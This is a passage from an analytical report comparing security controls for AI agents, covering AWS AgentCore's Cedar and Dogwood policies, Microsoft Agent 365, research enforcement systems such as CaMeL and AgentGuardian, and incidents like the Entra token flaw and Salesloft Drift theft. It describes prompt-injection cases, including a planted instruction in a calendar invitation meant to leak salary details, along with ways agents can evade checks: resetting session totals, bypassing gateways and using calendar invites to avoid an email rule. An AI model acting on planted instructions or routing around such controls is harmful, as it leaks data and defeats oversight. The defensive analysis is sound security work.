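Surapani and colleagues object that this kind of translation is circular. If a model writes the policy that controls it, someone who manipulates its prompt can expand its authority. AgentCore should mostly avoid this problem, because an administrator requests the policy before the agent starts work, so the emails and web pages the agent reads later don't affect it. The other half of their objection still applies, because a person who can't read Cedar has no reliable way to confirm that the translation is faithful, and such people have the most to gain from writing policies in English.

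### Content filters as conditions

In June 2026, AWS made its content filters, Bedrock Guardrails, available inside these policies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the filters check each tool's inputs and outputs for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. A policy can then use the result as a condition, for example to deny a payment if the request contains an account number or its prompt-attack score is too high.

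AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises "deterministic enforcement", and the same score does always produce the same decision, but the score is a filter's estimate. If the filter doesn't detect the planted instruction in a flight listing, the policy will allow the call every time. At launch, the filters worked in only five regions, so a customer in Frankfurt could use Cedar policies but not guardrails within them.

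### Dogwood and the history of a session

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a $1,500 limit per charge doesn't prevent ten charges of $1,400. AWS has published a second language, Dogwood, for rules that also depend on what the agent did earlier. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), an interpreter checks the recorded events and adds the result to the facts Cedar receives about the request. Cedar then decides as usual. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

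A Dogwood version of the payment permit might be:

```
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___charge_card",
    resource
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"Flights___get_quote"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.fare: context.input.amount
    }
}
when { context.input.amount <= 1500 };
```

The agent may now pay only a fare that it was quoted within the past hour. If the airline raises the fare from $847 to $1,320, the agent has to get a new quote before paying. The company would have to replace the old permit with this one. If it kept both, the old permit would still allow the payment, and the new condition would have no effect. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses the same pattern to prevent an agent from sending money to a made-up account number, by requiring the destination to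 match an account that an earlier lookup returned.

For each action, AgentCore records a request event when the policies authorise the call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when the policies deny the call or the tool fails. A rule that counts the wrong kind of event can fail. InfoQ relays an AWS example in which an agent sends three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has finished, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. The two policies differ by a single word, and a test that sent the transfers one after another would not reveal the mistake.

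The history covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier, so a caller can reset a spending total by starting a new session. AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. They don't protect against an attacker who controls the language model either, if the model can influence the identifier. A condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that changing one of these policies also ends the open sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history. An administrator who lowers a spending cap therefore also resets the total spent so far.

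Dogwood also lacks the mathematical analysis that AWS presents as Cedar's main attraction. InfoQ reports that AWS made a separate language instead of extending Cedar because the analysis tools can't handle conditions about the past. Customers therefore can't mathematically check what a set of rules allows if it includes rules about a series of calls.

AgentCore connects the calls in a session by passing a token from one component to the next. Its own gateways and runtimes pass it automatically, which is a convenience of buying both from one supplier. A customer who puts another company's gateway between AgentCore components has to write code to forward the token. The gateway and its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region, so a business that keeps its payment systems in a separate account can't use these rules to control them.

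### Calls that never reach the gateway

AWS says that enforcement covers tool traffic that goes through the gateway. As with the clerk's mail gateway, an agent that can reach the service by another route is not subject to the policies. In the same post, AWS calls the gateway "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", which is a much broader claim.

Some of the other routes are AWS products. The November 2026 entries in AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* include a web search service that an agent's code can call without a gateway. Similarly, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) explains that Cedar policies can stop one user from accessing another's stored memories, but only after the customer puts the memory service behind a gateway.

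The November release also lets a company set limits on access to AgentCore resources across all its accounts. For example, a gateway can refuse tokens from an unfamiliar issuer. These limits apply only to requests that reach AgentCore, so they too miss a call that goes straight to an outside payment service. Even with one supplier for all the controls, the company has to block that route itself, as it would with a modular stack. It does this by keeping the payment key out of the agent's runtime and restricting which addresses the runtime can contact.

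### Microsoft's inventory of agents

Employees install agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code on their own computers, and developers start others on several clouds. An agent that nobody has registered probably doesn't use the company's gateway either. Microsoft offers Agent 365, generally available since 1 May 2026, to address this problem. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* says it combines a registry of a company's agents, including those from other makers, with controls from Microsoft's security products.

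Entra, Microsoft's directory of users and programs, handles identity. Its Agent ID feature gives agents their own entries in the directory, so administrators can manage them much as they manage employees. Purview applies a company's data-protection rules. Defender detects threats, and Intune manages employees' devices. Together they look for agents on Windows computers, beginning with OpenClaw, and Intune can block the common ways of running it. At launch, only customers in an early-access programme could detect and block agents this way. Entra's network controls, which were available to everyone, can restrict an agent on an employee's device to approved websites and filter the files it moves.

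These controls act on the device and the network connection, so they can reach agents that never use a tool gateway. But a search of managed Windows computers would miss an agent on an employee's private Mac. The controls also seem less precise than AgentCore's, since Microsoft gives no example of a rule as specific as "pay airlines at most $1,500". Microsoft planned a June 2026 preview of a feature that would block coding agents when they behave maliciously. That feature depends on recognising bad behaviour, whereas AgentCore refuses any action that nobody has permitted.

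The registry can also synchronise with Amazon's Bedrock and with Google Cloud. Microsoft announced this as a public preview in May 2026. Companies could use the preview to discover and list their agents on those platforms from Microsoft's registry, and Microsoft said they would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete them too. It announced no exchange of policies, so the rules about what a Bedrock agent may do would stay with AWS.

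Google's equivalent is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Surapani and colleagues, who use the old name, report that it attaches an OAuth credential to each tool. Microsoft Azure gives each agent a platform-managed identity with role-based permissions. The researchers find the same pattern in both as in Amazon's Bedrock Agents: the platform confirms the agent's identity, and the permissions list the operations it may perform, but nothing represents the person it is acting for.

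### The open layers and the closed ones

The open parts of both products are mostly languages and protocols, while the services that enforce the rules belong to the vendor.

| Product and layer | Open part | Part that runs only on the vendor's service |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore: tool calls | MCP | The gateway |
| AgentCore: identity | OAuth tokens | The token that links the calls in a session |
| AgentCore: rules for one call | Cedar's language, decision engine and analysis tool | The managed policy engine and the translation from English |
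| AgentCore: rules for a session | Dogwood's language and a test interpreter | The production engine and the session history |
| AgentCore: content checks | None | Bedrock Guardrails |
| AgentCore: audit | None | Decision logs in CloudWatch |
| Agent 365: inventory | Entries for agents from other makers | The registry |
| Agent 365: controls | None | Entra, Purview, Defender and Intune |

Cedar is the most open of these layers. Anyone can run its engine without AWS, and AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* announced Cedar's move to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a vendor-neutral host for early-stage open-source projects. A customer who leaves AgentCore could keep its policies but would have to edit them, because they use AgentCore's own types of user, action and gateway.

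Dogwood is open in a weaker sense. Its licence allows anyone to use and change the code, but InfoQ reports that AWS intends the published interpreter for experiments and does not yet accept outside contributions. To use Dogwood in production without AgentCore, a company would need its own event history, with trustworthy timestamps, durable storage and strict separation between customers. Rules about past events cannot be enforced reliably without a reliable record of those events, which AgentCore provides as part of the service.

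Agent 365 is open mainly in which agents it can list. Microsoft also publishes the open Agent Control Specification, but did not mention the specification when it launched Agent 365.

### Ratings of three arrangements

Surapani and colleagues come closest to comparing the two designs. They rated three arrangements against seven requirements, using "complete", "substantial", "partial" and "none". The first is an MCP server with OAuth inside one organisation, which resembles part of the modular stack. The second is Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In the third, an agent in one organisation passes work to an agent in another, and the two share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log.

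| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: tracing a call to the agent and the person behind it | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation: recording what authority was handed over | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Attenuation: passing on no more authority than one received | None | None | None |
| Aggregation: limiting what an agent can accumulate over a task | None | None | None |
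| Time limits: ending authority when it is no longer needed | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Enforcement: checking each call before it runs | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Audit: keeping records that resist tampering | Partial | Substantial | None |

Bedrock Agents does better on attribution because AWS vouches for the role an agent runs under and can trace every call to that role, although this still doesn't identify the human. It does better on audit because the provider manages the log. It does worse on delegation because its permissions name the functions an agent may call but contain nothing about the user's task, while OAuth scopes are somewhat more structured. It has no advantage on attenuation. When one Bedrock agent calls another, the second works with the permissions of its own role, so a $1,500 limit on the first would not carry over.

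The ratings deserve only moderate weight. Surapani and colleagues rated documentation, which for Bedrock Agents comes from AWS, and did not examine any deployment. They also put together the third arrangement themselves as an illustration, and because it had no shared identity, vocabulary or log, it was bound to score badly on attribution and audit.

Bedrock Agents is also a different product from AgentCore, so its ratings don't carry over. The reviewers complain that none of the three arrangements checks a call's arguments or the steps that led to it. In AgentCore, Cedar policies check the arguments, and Dogwood policies check earlier steps within a session. AgentCore can also identify the logged-in user to the policy engine, so the human need not be missing from the decision. Neither Cedar nor Dogwood narrows an agent's authority when that agent hands work to another, so AgentCore would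 probably get the same rating for attenuation.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that the strongest available arrangement combines MCP's scopes, Bedrock's identity and logging, and an independent enforcement point that examines each call in context. AgentCore now offers a version of all three from one supplier, but its enforcement point is not independent of that supplier.

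## Can separate checks catch a harmful sequence of permitted actions?

An analyst asks an agent to summarise a confidential sales forecast and email a colleague about it. She is allowed to read the forecast and send email, so the agent is too. If a mistake or a planted instruction puts an outside address on the message, the agent leaks the forecast even though each call was permitted.

A check that handles one request at a time has no good way to prevent this. It receives the email's sender, recipient and text, but no record of the file the agent opened a minute earlier, so it has to treat the message like any other email to an outside address. The company could forbid agents to send outside email or to read confidential files, but either rule would also block legitimate work. A content filter could search the message for passages from the forecast, but it might miss a summary in different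 words.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe the same difficulty in terms of permissions. A company might let an agent hold permission to read sensitive data or permission to publish outside the company, but never both. A check that separately compares each permission with a list of allowed ones would approve both, because each is on the list. The rule restricts the combination, so the check has to examine all the permissions the agent holds.

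*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies suggesting that the problem is common. Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one that proposed single-use grants) fed varied inputs to 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. Li and colleagues built attack sequences in which each prompt scored below 2% for harmfulness. The full sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight language models, and the best defence they tried reduced that rate by only 28.8%. Both results are evidence against relying on checks of single calls, though neither study measured how often such attacks happen to real companies.

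### The case for deciding once

Tallam proposes a five-plane architecture in response to the way companies divide security decisions today. When an agent reschedules a meeting and notifies everyone, the action may need approval from a firewall, an identity provider, a device check and a data-classification system. Each evaluates only part of the information and keeps its own log. None has access to the agent's plan or the full delegation chain, so all four can give correct approvals and still let through an action that nobody authorised.

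Tallam would give the decision to one component, the reasoning plane. For each proposed action, it receives the delegation chain, the agent's plan, the state of the session and the earlier decisions. It returns a verdict, an instruction for each of the other four planes and the beginning of an evidence record. The other planes only carry out their instructions. When the agent opens the sales forecast, they might do the following:

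| Plane | Action |
|---|---|
| Network | Allow an encrypted connection to the document store |
| Identity | Issue a short-lived credential with reduced permissions |
| Endpoint | Confirm that the agent's runtime meets the company's security requirements |
| Data | Limit the search to documents that the analyst may read |

Each plane reports whether it succeeded, and the architecture combines these reports with the decision in one signed record. If a plane that has to act before the call can't do its part, the call does not go ahead.

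The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the record closes. If the plan already includes an email to an outside address, the reasoning plane can stop the agent or ask the analyst before the agent opens the forecast.

If the outside address turns up later, Tallam relies on the intersection rule, which limits an agent to the permissions that every member of its delegation chain holds. The rule alone would not prevent the leak, because both the analyst and the agent may read the forecast and send email. Tallam's solution is to add another link to the chain once the agent has read something confidential:

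| Link in the chain | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Analyst | Read forecast, write draft, send inside, send outside |
| Agent | Read forecast, write draft, send inside, send outside |
| Link added after the agent reads the forecast | Read forecast, write draft, send inside |

"Send outside" is missing from the last set, so it isn't in the intersection. If the agent tries to email an outside address, an ordinary permission check blocks the email. Adding more links can never enlarge the intersection, so a sub-agent that joins later can't regain the missing permission.

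Tallam also ties rules to what an action does instead of which tool performs it. If a company requires approval for outside email, an agent can avoid the rule by adding an outsider to a meeting, because the calendar then sends that person an invitation with the meeting's details. Under this scheme, the email and calendar tools both need permission to send information outside the company, and any use of that permission requires approval. Somebody still has to recognise that the calendar tool can send information outside the company.

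The design depends heavily on the runtime, the program that runs the agent. Nearly every runtime lets an outside component intercept a tool call just before it happens, but Tallam acknowledges that few let one inspect the plan. Many agents have no explicit plan because the model chooses one step at a time. Where a plan exists, the model wrote it, and a manipulated model could presumably write a harmless plan and then depart from it. The calls an agent has already made are therefore better evidence than those it plans to make.

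### Tests of the five-plane prototype

Tallam built the part that makes decisions and tested it with a simulated agent and simulated planes.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the prototype compute the intersection correctly? | Yes, for all 5,000 random delegation chains |
| Does it reject attempts to pass on a permission that the sender lacks? | Yes, all 5,000 |
| How long does a decision take, with 32 policy clauses? | 5 to 15 microseconds on average |
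| Does a partial set of records still cover everything the agent did? | Yes, in all 1,000 simulated workflows |
| Does the log reveal a deleted record? | In 88.2% of 2,000 trials, and in all of them after a change |

The timing result is encouraging, because an agent's action usually takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds. But it covers only the decision, and Tallam expects the data plane to be the slow part of a full system. The deletion test exposed a weakness in logs that link each record to the one before. If someone deletes the last record, no later record refers to it, so the deletion goes unnoticed. Regularly signing the latest record fixed this.

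Tallam also replayed the leak, and the prototype removed the permission to send outside, as intended. This confirms that the code follows its rule, but the rule was written for this attack. The tests do not show how the prototype would handle attacks that the policy's author did not foresee, or how often its rules would block legitimate work.

Tallam did not evaluate the full system, and calls this gap the paper's most important open problem. Such an evaluation would connect the architecture to a live agent and run it on a benchmark such as AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in areas like email, banking and travel booking, and 629 security tests.

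Even if such a test went well, it would support having a single decision point, but not buying everything from a single supplier. Tallam expects companies to keep their existing firewalls, identity providers and log stores, provided that each can accept an instruction and report the outcome. The decision point could use an existing policy engine for ordinary requests, with an extra layer to handle the session's history. The argument is against several components deciding independently, so a company could still use parts from five suppliers if only one component made the decisions.

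### Giving a separate engine a memory

A policy engine such as Open Policy Agent keeps no memory between requests, but the program that calls it can. Preventing the analyst's leak takes only one fact about the past, which is the sensitivity of the most confidential material the agent has read in this session. The gateway can store that fact as a label and send it along with each request. A simplified pair of rules might be:

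```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "send_email"
    input.context.recipient_domain == "company.example"
}

allow if {
    input.action == "send_email"
    input.context.session_label in {"public", "internal"}
}
```

The agent may always write to colleagues, but it may write to outsiders only while the label is "public" or "internal". Once it opens the forecast, the gateway raises the label to "confidential", and the engine refuses any later email to an outside address. The context field in an AuthZEN request could carry the label, as could the snapshot in the Agent Control Specification.

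Tallam objects that putting session state into the input of a stateless engine causes errors and slows the engine down. That seems plausible if the state is a full transcript of a long session, but much less so if it is a single word. Tallam's benchmark does not test either case.

Maintaining the label is harder. Every read has to raise it, and every email request has to include it. If the agent reads files through one gateway and sends email through another, the two gateways must share the label. As with AgentCore's session token, this connection is ready-made only when one supplier provides both. The company can still replace the engine, but it now depends on whichever component stores the session's state.

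An attacker may also try to escape the label by starting a new session, which AWS acknowledges as a limitation of Dogwood. Zhu and Wang avoid a similar problem by attaching limits to whoever ultimately controls the agents. If one owner applies for free computing accounts under four aliases, the aliases count as one applicant, and a new grant of authority does not reset the count. A company could similarly attach the sensitivity label to the analyst's account, but it would need a rule for lowering the label, or she could never use an agent to email a customer again.

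### Combining the policies of several tools

Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose a more systematic version of the label. Every tool comes with a short policy, which its developer or the company's security team writes in a common format. When a session begins, a program combines the policies of all the tools the agent may use and applies the strictest value of each. With invented values, the analyst's two tools might combine like this:

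| Part of the policy | File reader | Email tool | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity of data | Confidential | Internal | Confidential |
| May data leave the company? | No | Yes | No |
| Permitted networks | Office, cloud | Cloud, partner | Cloud |
| Longest session | 8 hours | 48 hours | 8 hours |

The policies also cover the direction of data flow and a list of standard NIST security controls. For each control, a tool can specify "allow", "restrict" or "deny", and the strictest setting applies to the whole session.

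The program rejects this combination before the agent does anything, because the email tool sends data outside, which is not allowed in this session. It would reject the pair even without the ban in the file reader's policy, because no session with confidential data may include a tool that sends data outside. The rejection message lists the conflicting policies so that an administrator can find the cause.

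Adding a tool can make the combined policy stricter but never looser. The program has to combine all the tools at once, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run on networks A and B, a second on B and C, and a third on A and C. Every pair of tools has a network in common, but no network is allowed for all three.

Schneider and colleagues offer two modes, which differ in how they treat tools with lower clearance. Suppose a database tool handles confidential data and a planning tool has clearance only for internal data. The planning tool might receive records without the safeguards they require, even though no data leaves the company. Clearance mode, the default, rejects this combination of tools. Taint mode accepts it and treats everything the planning tool produces as confidential.

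They tested both modes on a catalogue of 32 tools with 16 policies between them:

| Mode | Pairs of policies rejected | Groups of three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Taint | 42.5% | 60.5% |

Sixteen policies form 560 groups of three, so clearance mode leaves about 25 of those groups usable. That could be a serious restriction for an agent that needs several kinds of tool. The percentages measure how strict the rules are on this catalogue, and would change with different policies. They don't measure accuracy, because Schneider and colleagues counted combinations of policies rather than attacks, and a program that rejected every combination would score 100%.

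Combining policies in advance relies on each tool's declared sensitivity, but the data a tool handles may be more sensitive than declared. If a file reader with an "internal" policy opens a confidential file, the combined policy is too lenient. A later phase of the design therefore tracks the data while the agent works. The session's label can rise but never fall, and if the next call would then break a policy, the system revokes the session before that call. Revoking the session is harsher than Tallam's solution, which removes one permission and lets the agent finish the rest of its work.

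For sessions with many tools, Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting the work into smaller parts and checking each one separately. This makes conflicts rarer, but it can also miss forbidden combinations that span more than one part. If the agent reads the forecast in one part and sends the email in the next, neither part contains the forbidden combination. Giving each part the right starting label would prevent this, and the program can accept one, but the label defaults to "public" when nobody supplies it.

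A session label also blocks unrelated actions. After reading the forecast, the agent can't email a restaurant to book a table, even though the booking has nothing to do with the forecast. A system could instead label each piece of data and check where the contents of the email came from. That would allow the booking, but Surapani and colleagues list tracking labels through summaries and stored memories as an open research problem. A session label doesn't need this tracking because it applies to everything the agent does afterwards, however the model rewrites the text.

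Neither kind of label covers facts that become sensitive only in combination. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can read a person's calendar, location, email and contacts, which together may reveal a relationship that none of them reveals alone. If all four sources are labelled "internal", the highest label is still "internal", and the agent may send its conclusion to anyone cleared for internal data. The reviewers examined ten families of security mechanism and found none that limits what an agent may piece together over a task. The closest, which they rated as partial, were systems that track the flow of information or the origin of data.

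### One denied request at six enforcement points

A rule about sequences works only if the component applying it has the history of earlier calls and can stop the next one. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted instruction to send her salary details to an outside address.

The system gives the assistant permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else. It allows the request for the meetings and labels the text of the invitations as untrusted. It denies the assistant's next request, to look up the salary in the personnel system, because the request falls outside the task and its arguments came from untrusted text. It denies the attempt to send an email for the same reasons. It records both denials in a tamper-evident log, and the user can confirm each refusal, approve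 the action once or approve a narrower version.

At no point does the system have to recognise the planted text as an attack. Surapani and colleagues constructed the example by hand, however, and it assumes that the enforcement point has all the necessary facts. They then consider what would happen to the email request at different places in the system:

| Place | Information available | Likely outcome |
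|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | It can block the email, but it can't trace the address to the invitation unless another component supplies the labels |
| Guard in the program that coordinates the agents | The task, the earlier steps and the labels | It can deny the email for the right reasons, but only if the call passes through this program |
| Wrapper around the email tool | The recipient | It can forbid outside addresses, but it can't distinguish this email from one the user requested |
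| Gateway in front of the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | Without more information, it must deny all outside email or allow this one |
| Sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | It can cut off the email service altogether, but it can't judge a particular email |
| The email service | Usually just the holder of the credential | It can refuse a call that bypassed all the other checks, if the credential lacks permission to send |

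These outcomes are why the reviewers recommend checking in several of the places, but the checks can still fail together if they rely on the same wrong information.

The choice between a platform and a modular stack is less clear-cut as a result. The guard in the coordinating program has the most information but is the hardest to replace, because developers write it for one agent framework. A gateway is easier to replace, but it needs labels from the framework to make a good decision. If the gateway and the framework come from separate suppliers, they need an agreed format for the labels, and the gateway needs some way to confirm that the labels are genuine.

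The calendar example is also easier than the analyst's case. The user asked only for a summary, so a narrow permission would have stopped the email even if the system had kept no history. If she had asked the assistant to email the summary to everyone at the meetings, including some outsiders, the task would have required permission to send. The system would then have had to judge the email by where its address and contents came from. Narrow permissions are a simple way to prevent many harmful sequences, but the difficult cases remain, where the task requires both reading and sending.

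### Tests of add-on enforcement

Researchers have built several systems that control an agent's actions without replacing the whole platform around it. Four of them differ mostly in where they act and who supplies the rules:

| System | Source of the rules | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Policies that people write in a special language | On each tool call, without changes to the agent's internal workings |
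| AgentBound | Declarative policies for MCP servers | At the boundary where those servers run, without changes to the servers |
| AgentGuardian | Records of the agent's normal behaviour | Inside the agent's program, before each tool call |
| CaMeL | The user's original request, plus rules about where data may go | In the interpreter that runs the agent's steps |

Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call, and a policy can allow the call, deny it or substitute an alternative. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentGuardian* that Progent's policy language can also express conditions about time, so a policy author could forbid sending outside email after reading a confidential file. AgentBound restricts each MCP server's access to the computer it runs on, which is often broad. This leaves an attacker with fewer tools to combine, but it does not by itself check whether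 an email follows the reading of a confidential file.

According to Abaev and colleagues, earlier research found that strict rules on tool inputs can bring attack success rates close to zero. They object that people have to write those rules. For a travel agent, someone would have to list every destination a customer might ask about.

AgentGuardian learns its rules instead. During a trial period, it records which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what inputs. It then generalises from the inputs, for example by replacing a list of colleagues' addresses with a pattern that matches any address at the company. It also builds a graph of the steps, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one normal session. After the trial period, it raises an alarm or stops the agent when a call doesn't fit the graph or the input patterns.

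This should stop an agent from suddenly exporting a database if it never did so in the trial. It is less helpful when the harmful sequence looks like a normal one. Abaev and colleagues describe an assistant that attaches documents to meeting reminders, so it routinely reads a file and then sends an email. An attacker who wants a confidential file needs the same two steps in the same order. The graph would allow them, so protection would have to come from the rules about which file and which recipient are allowed. The method also depends on nothing malicious happening during the trial, and it may block a legitimate request that nobody made in that period.

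Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications and report that it detected malicious and misleading inputs while the agents continued to work normally. They also report that it caught some errors unrelated to attacks, such as wrong tool calls after the model hallucinated. Because the system has to learn each agent's usual behaviour separately, tests on two applications are limited evidence of how well it would work on others.

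CaMeL comes closest to solving the analyst's problem directly. It uses the user's request to work out the steps and the permitted data flows before the agent reads anything untrusted. Text in a file or an email can then supply data for a step, but it can't add a step or change the order. CaMeL also tracks where data came from and blocks it from going anywhere the rules don't permit. In principle, it could stop an email containing the forecast and still let the agent book a restaurant table.

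Tallam reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. That loss is small for a defence that blocks an entire class of attack, although a particular company might need some of the lost tasks. Tallam suggests that companies would more than make up the loss by deploying agents that they would otherwise consider too risky, but does not measure this. The figure also covers only a single agent, not agents that delegate work to one another.

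CaMeL is harder to separate from the agent than Progent or AgentBound is, because it changes how the agent turns a request into steps. A company can put a gateway in front of an existing agent fairly easily, but adding CaMeL means replacing the part of the agent that runs its plan. Systems that track data more closely seem to need more control over the agent itself.

These systems show that enforcement can come from someone other than the supplier of the agent or its tools. Nobody seems to have tested any of the four against a product such as AgentCore on the same tasks, so whether separate enforcement works better than a platform's own is unknown. AgentCore's policies might lower an agent's score by more or less than the seven points that CaMeL did, and they might stop more or fewer attacks.

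## How far does one fault or break-in spread?

The components that control an agent can crash, and outsiders can break into them. In a monolithic platform, one flaw in the identity service may affect every layer and every customer. A modular stack divides the functions among several suppliers, but it has more connections and credentials that can fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 2% chance per year of a serious break-in. A company with five independent suppliers then has about a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of at least one break-in per year, compared with 2% for a company with a single supplier. But a break-in at a single platform could do more damage. The intruder might control identity, policy, enforcement and audit at once, whereas an intruder in a separate log store could read payment records but not make payments.

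Real incidents give some idea of what these exposures lead to, but they can't show which design fails more often, because the ones that make the news are mostly large or unusual.

### A flaw in Microsoft's directory

In September 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed a flaw in Entra ID, the directory that handles identity for Agent 365. The Stack reports that an older interface failed to validate a type of token that Microsoft's services use among themselves. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw could have exposed any Entra tenant (one organisation's directory), "outside perhaps of national cloud deployments". *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains that an intruder could have made any change that a tenant's most powerful administrators can make, and could then have moved on to Microsoft 365 and Azure. MITRE's record, *CVE-2025-55241*, gives the flaw the maximum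 severity score of 10.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide within three days, added further restrictions on 6 August and told customers that they didn't need to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence of abuse, but Mollema's tests left no logs in the tenant he accessed, so customers couldn't check for themselves.

The danger came from how many organisations shared one identity provider, and buying the other layers elsewhere would not have removed it. If a company used Entra for identity and another supplier's policy engine, an intruder could have created a user with permission to make payments, and the engine would have approved that user's requests. The engine could have limited the damage only if it used some information from outside Entra, such as a spending limit in the finance system.

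### The AWS outage of October 2025

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use internally. AWS had divided this software into parts to make it resilient. One program wrote plans for directing traffic, and three independent copies of another program carried them out.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the copies interfered with each other. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, but it fell behind, and this was no longer true when it applied the plan. Another copy then deleted the outdated plan, which left the database without an address. The software could not recover, and engineers had to fix the problem by hand. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning against relying on the saved result of an earlier check applies here, although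 no attacker was involved.

The database was unreachable for just under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. New virtual servers failed to start, though those already running stayed up. Some load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, dropped connections. Many users couldn't sign in to the AWS console for about an hour and a half, and the service that issues temporary credentials had two periods of errors.

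Most of the damage from the AWS outage was in one region, Northern Virginia, but customers of the Redshift data service in every region could no longer run queries with their usual AWS credentials, because Redshift looked up users' groups through a service in Virginia. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* estimates that thousands of sites and apps crashed or slowed down.

To contain the outage, AWS engineers limited incoming work while queues cleared, and turned off an automatic process that was removing healthy servers. They also disabled the faulty address software worldwide until they could fix it.

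Some customers of independent identity suppliers lost login service too. WorkOS, which sells login services to software companies, ran partly on AWS. According to its *Service disruption on October 20, 2025* (2025), all requests to its AuthKit login product failed in the first two and a half hours, as did half of its single sign-on requests and 30% of its audit log requests. WorkOS needed credentials from AWS to open new database connections, and AuthKit's hosting provider had gone down with AWS.

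A second outage, lasting almost seven hours, began when WorkOS's supplier of feature flags (switches that turn software features on and off) had problems. WorkOS engineers first blamed the hosting provider, which also had an incident that day, and took nearly five hours to find the real cause. They restored service by changing how their software contacted the feature-flag supplier. A customer who had chosen WorkOS to avoid depending on AWS would still have depended on AWS, as well as on two more companies.

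### How much downtime do five components add?

Suppose a tool call needs five components, each of which works 99.9% of the time, and the stack fails closed, so the call stops if any component is down. If failures are independent, all five components work about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). These inputs and the other arrangements in the table are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Available | Hours lost in a 30-day month |
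|---|---|---|
| One component | 99.9% | 0.7 |
| Five components that fail independently | 99.5% | 3.6 |
| Five components, one of them with an independent spare | 99.6% | 2.9 |
| Five components that always fail at the same time | 99.9% | 0.7 |

A platform also has internal parts, so the first two rows may overstate its advantage. If it has five parts and every call needs all of them, each must work 99.98% of the time for the whole platform to reach 99.9%. A buyer should therefore compare the stack's 99.5% with the vendor's figure for the complete path of a call, not its figure for the gateway alone.

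When every component is necessary, as in the last row, it's better for them to fail together, because their downtime overlaps. WorkOS's first outage did little extra harm to a company that ran its own systems in Northern Virginia, since many of those systems were probably disrupted anyway. The second outage would have done more harm, because much of AWS had recovered by then. Spreading five necessary components across five clouds increases total downtime unless each component has a spare elsewhere.

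A stack can also lose fewer hours than this calculation suggests, because some calls don't need every component. An agent with a valid token can keep working while the authorisation server is down. During WorkOS's second outage, people who had already logged in stayed logged in. In the AWS outage, however, credentials on some Redshift servers expired before AWS could renew them, and AWS did not restore the last of the affected clusters until the following morning. Longer-lasting tokens would therefore reduce downtime, but they would also give thieves more time to use stolen ones.

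Monolithic agent designs "force every fault to become a full-system fault", according to AWS's *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers*. AWS advises AgentCore customers to treat the runtime, memory, gateway and identity layers as separate failure domains, so that one can fail while the others keep working. If long-term memory fails, for example, the agent can continue with what it has learned in the current session.

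This works less well for authorisation, because losing the policy check makes an agent unsafe, whereas losing its memory only makes it less useful. While the check is down, the company could allow only harmless actions, such as reading public pages, but someone would have to list these actions in advance.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams, connected to its customers' accounts at Salesforce and other services. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

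The theft extended beyond Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues, who investigated it for Google, found that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The intruder searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to services such as AWS and Snowflake. A customer could therefore lose control of a system it had never connected to Drift if an employee had once pasted its password into a support case.

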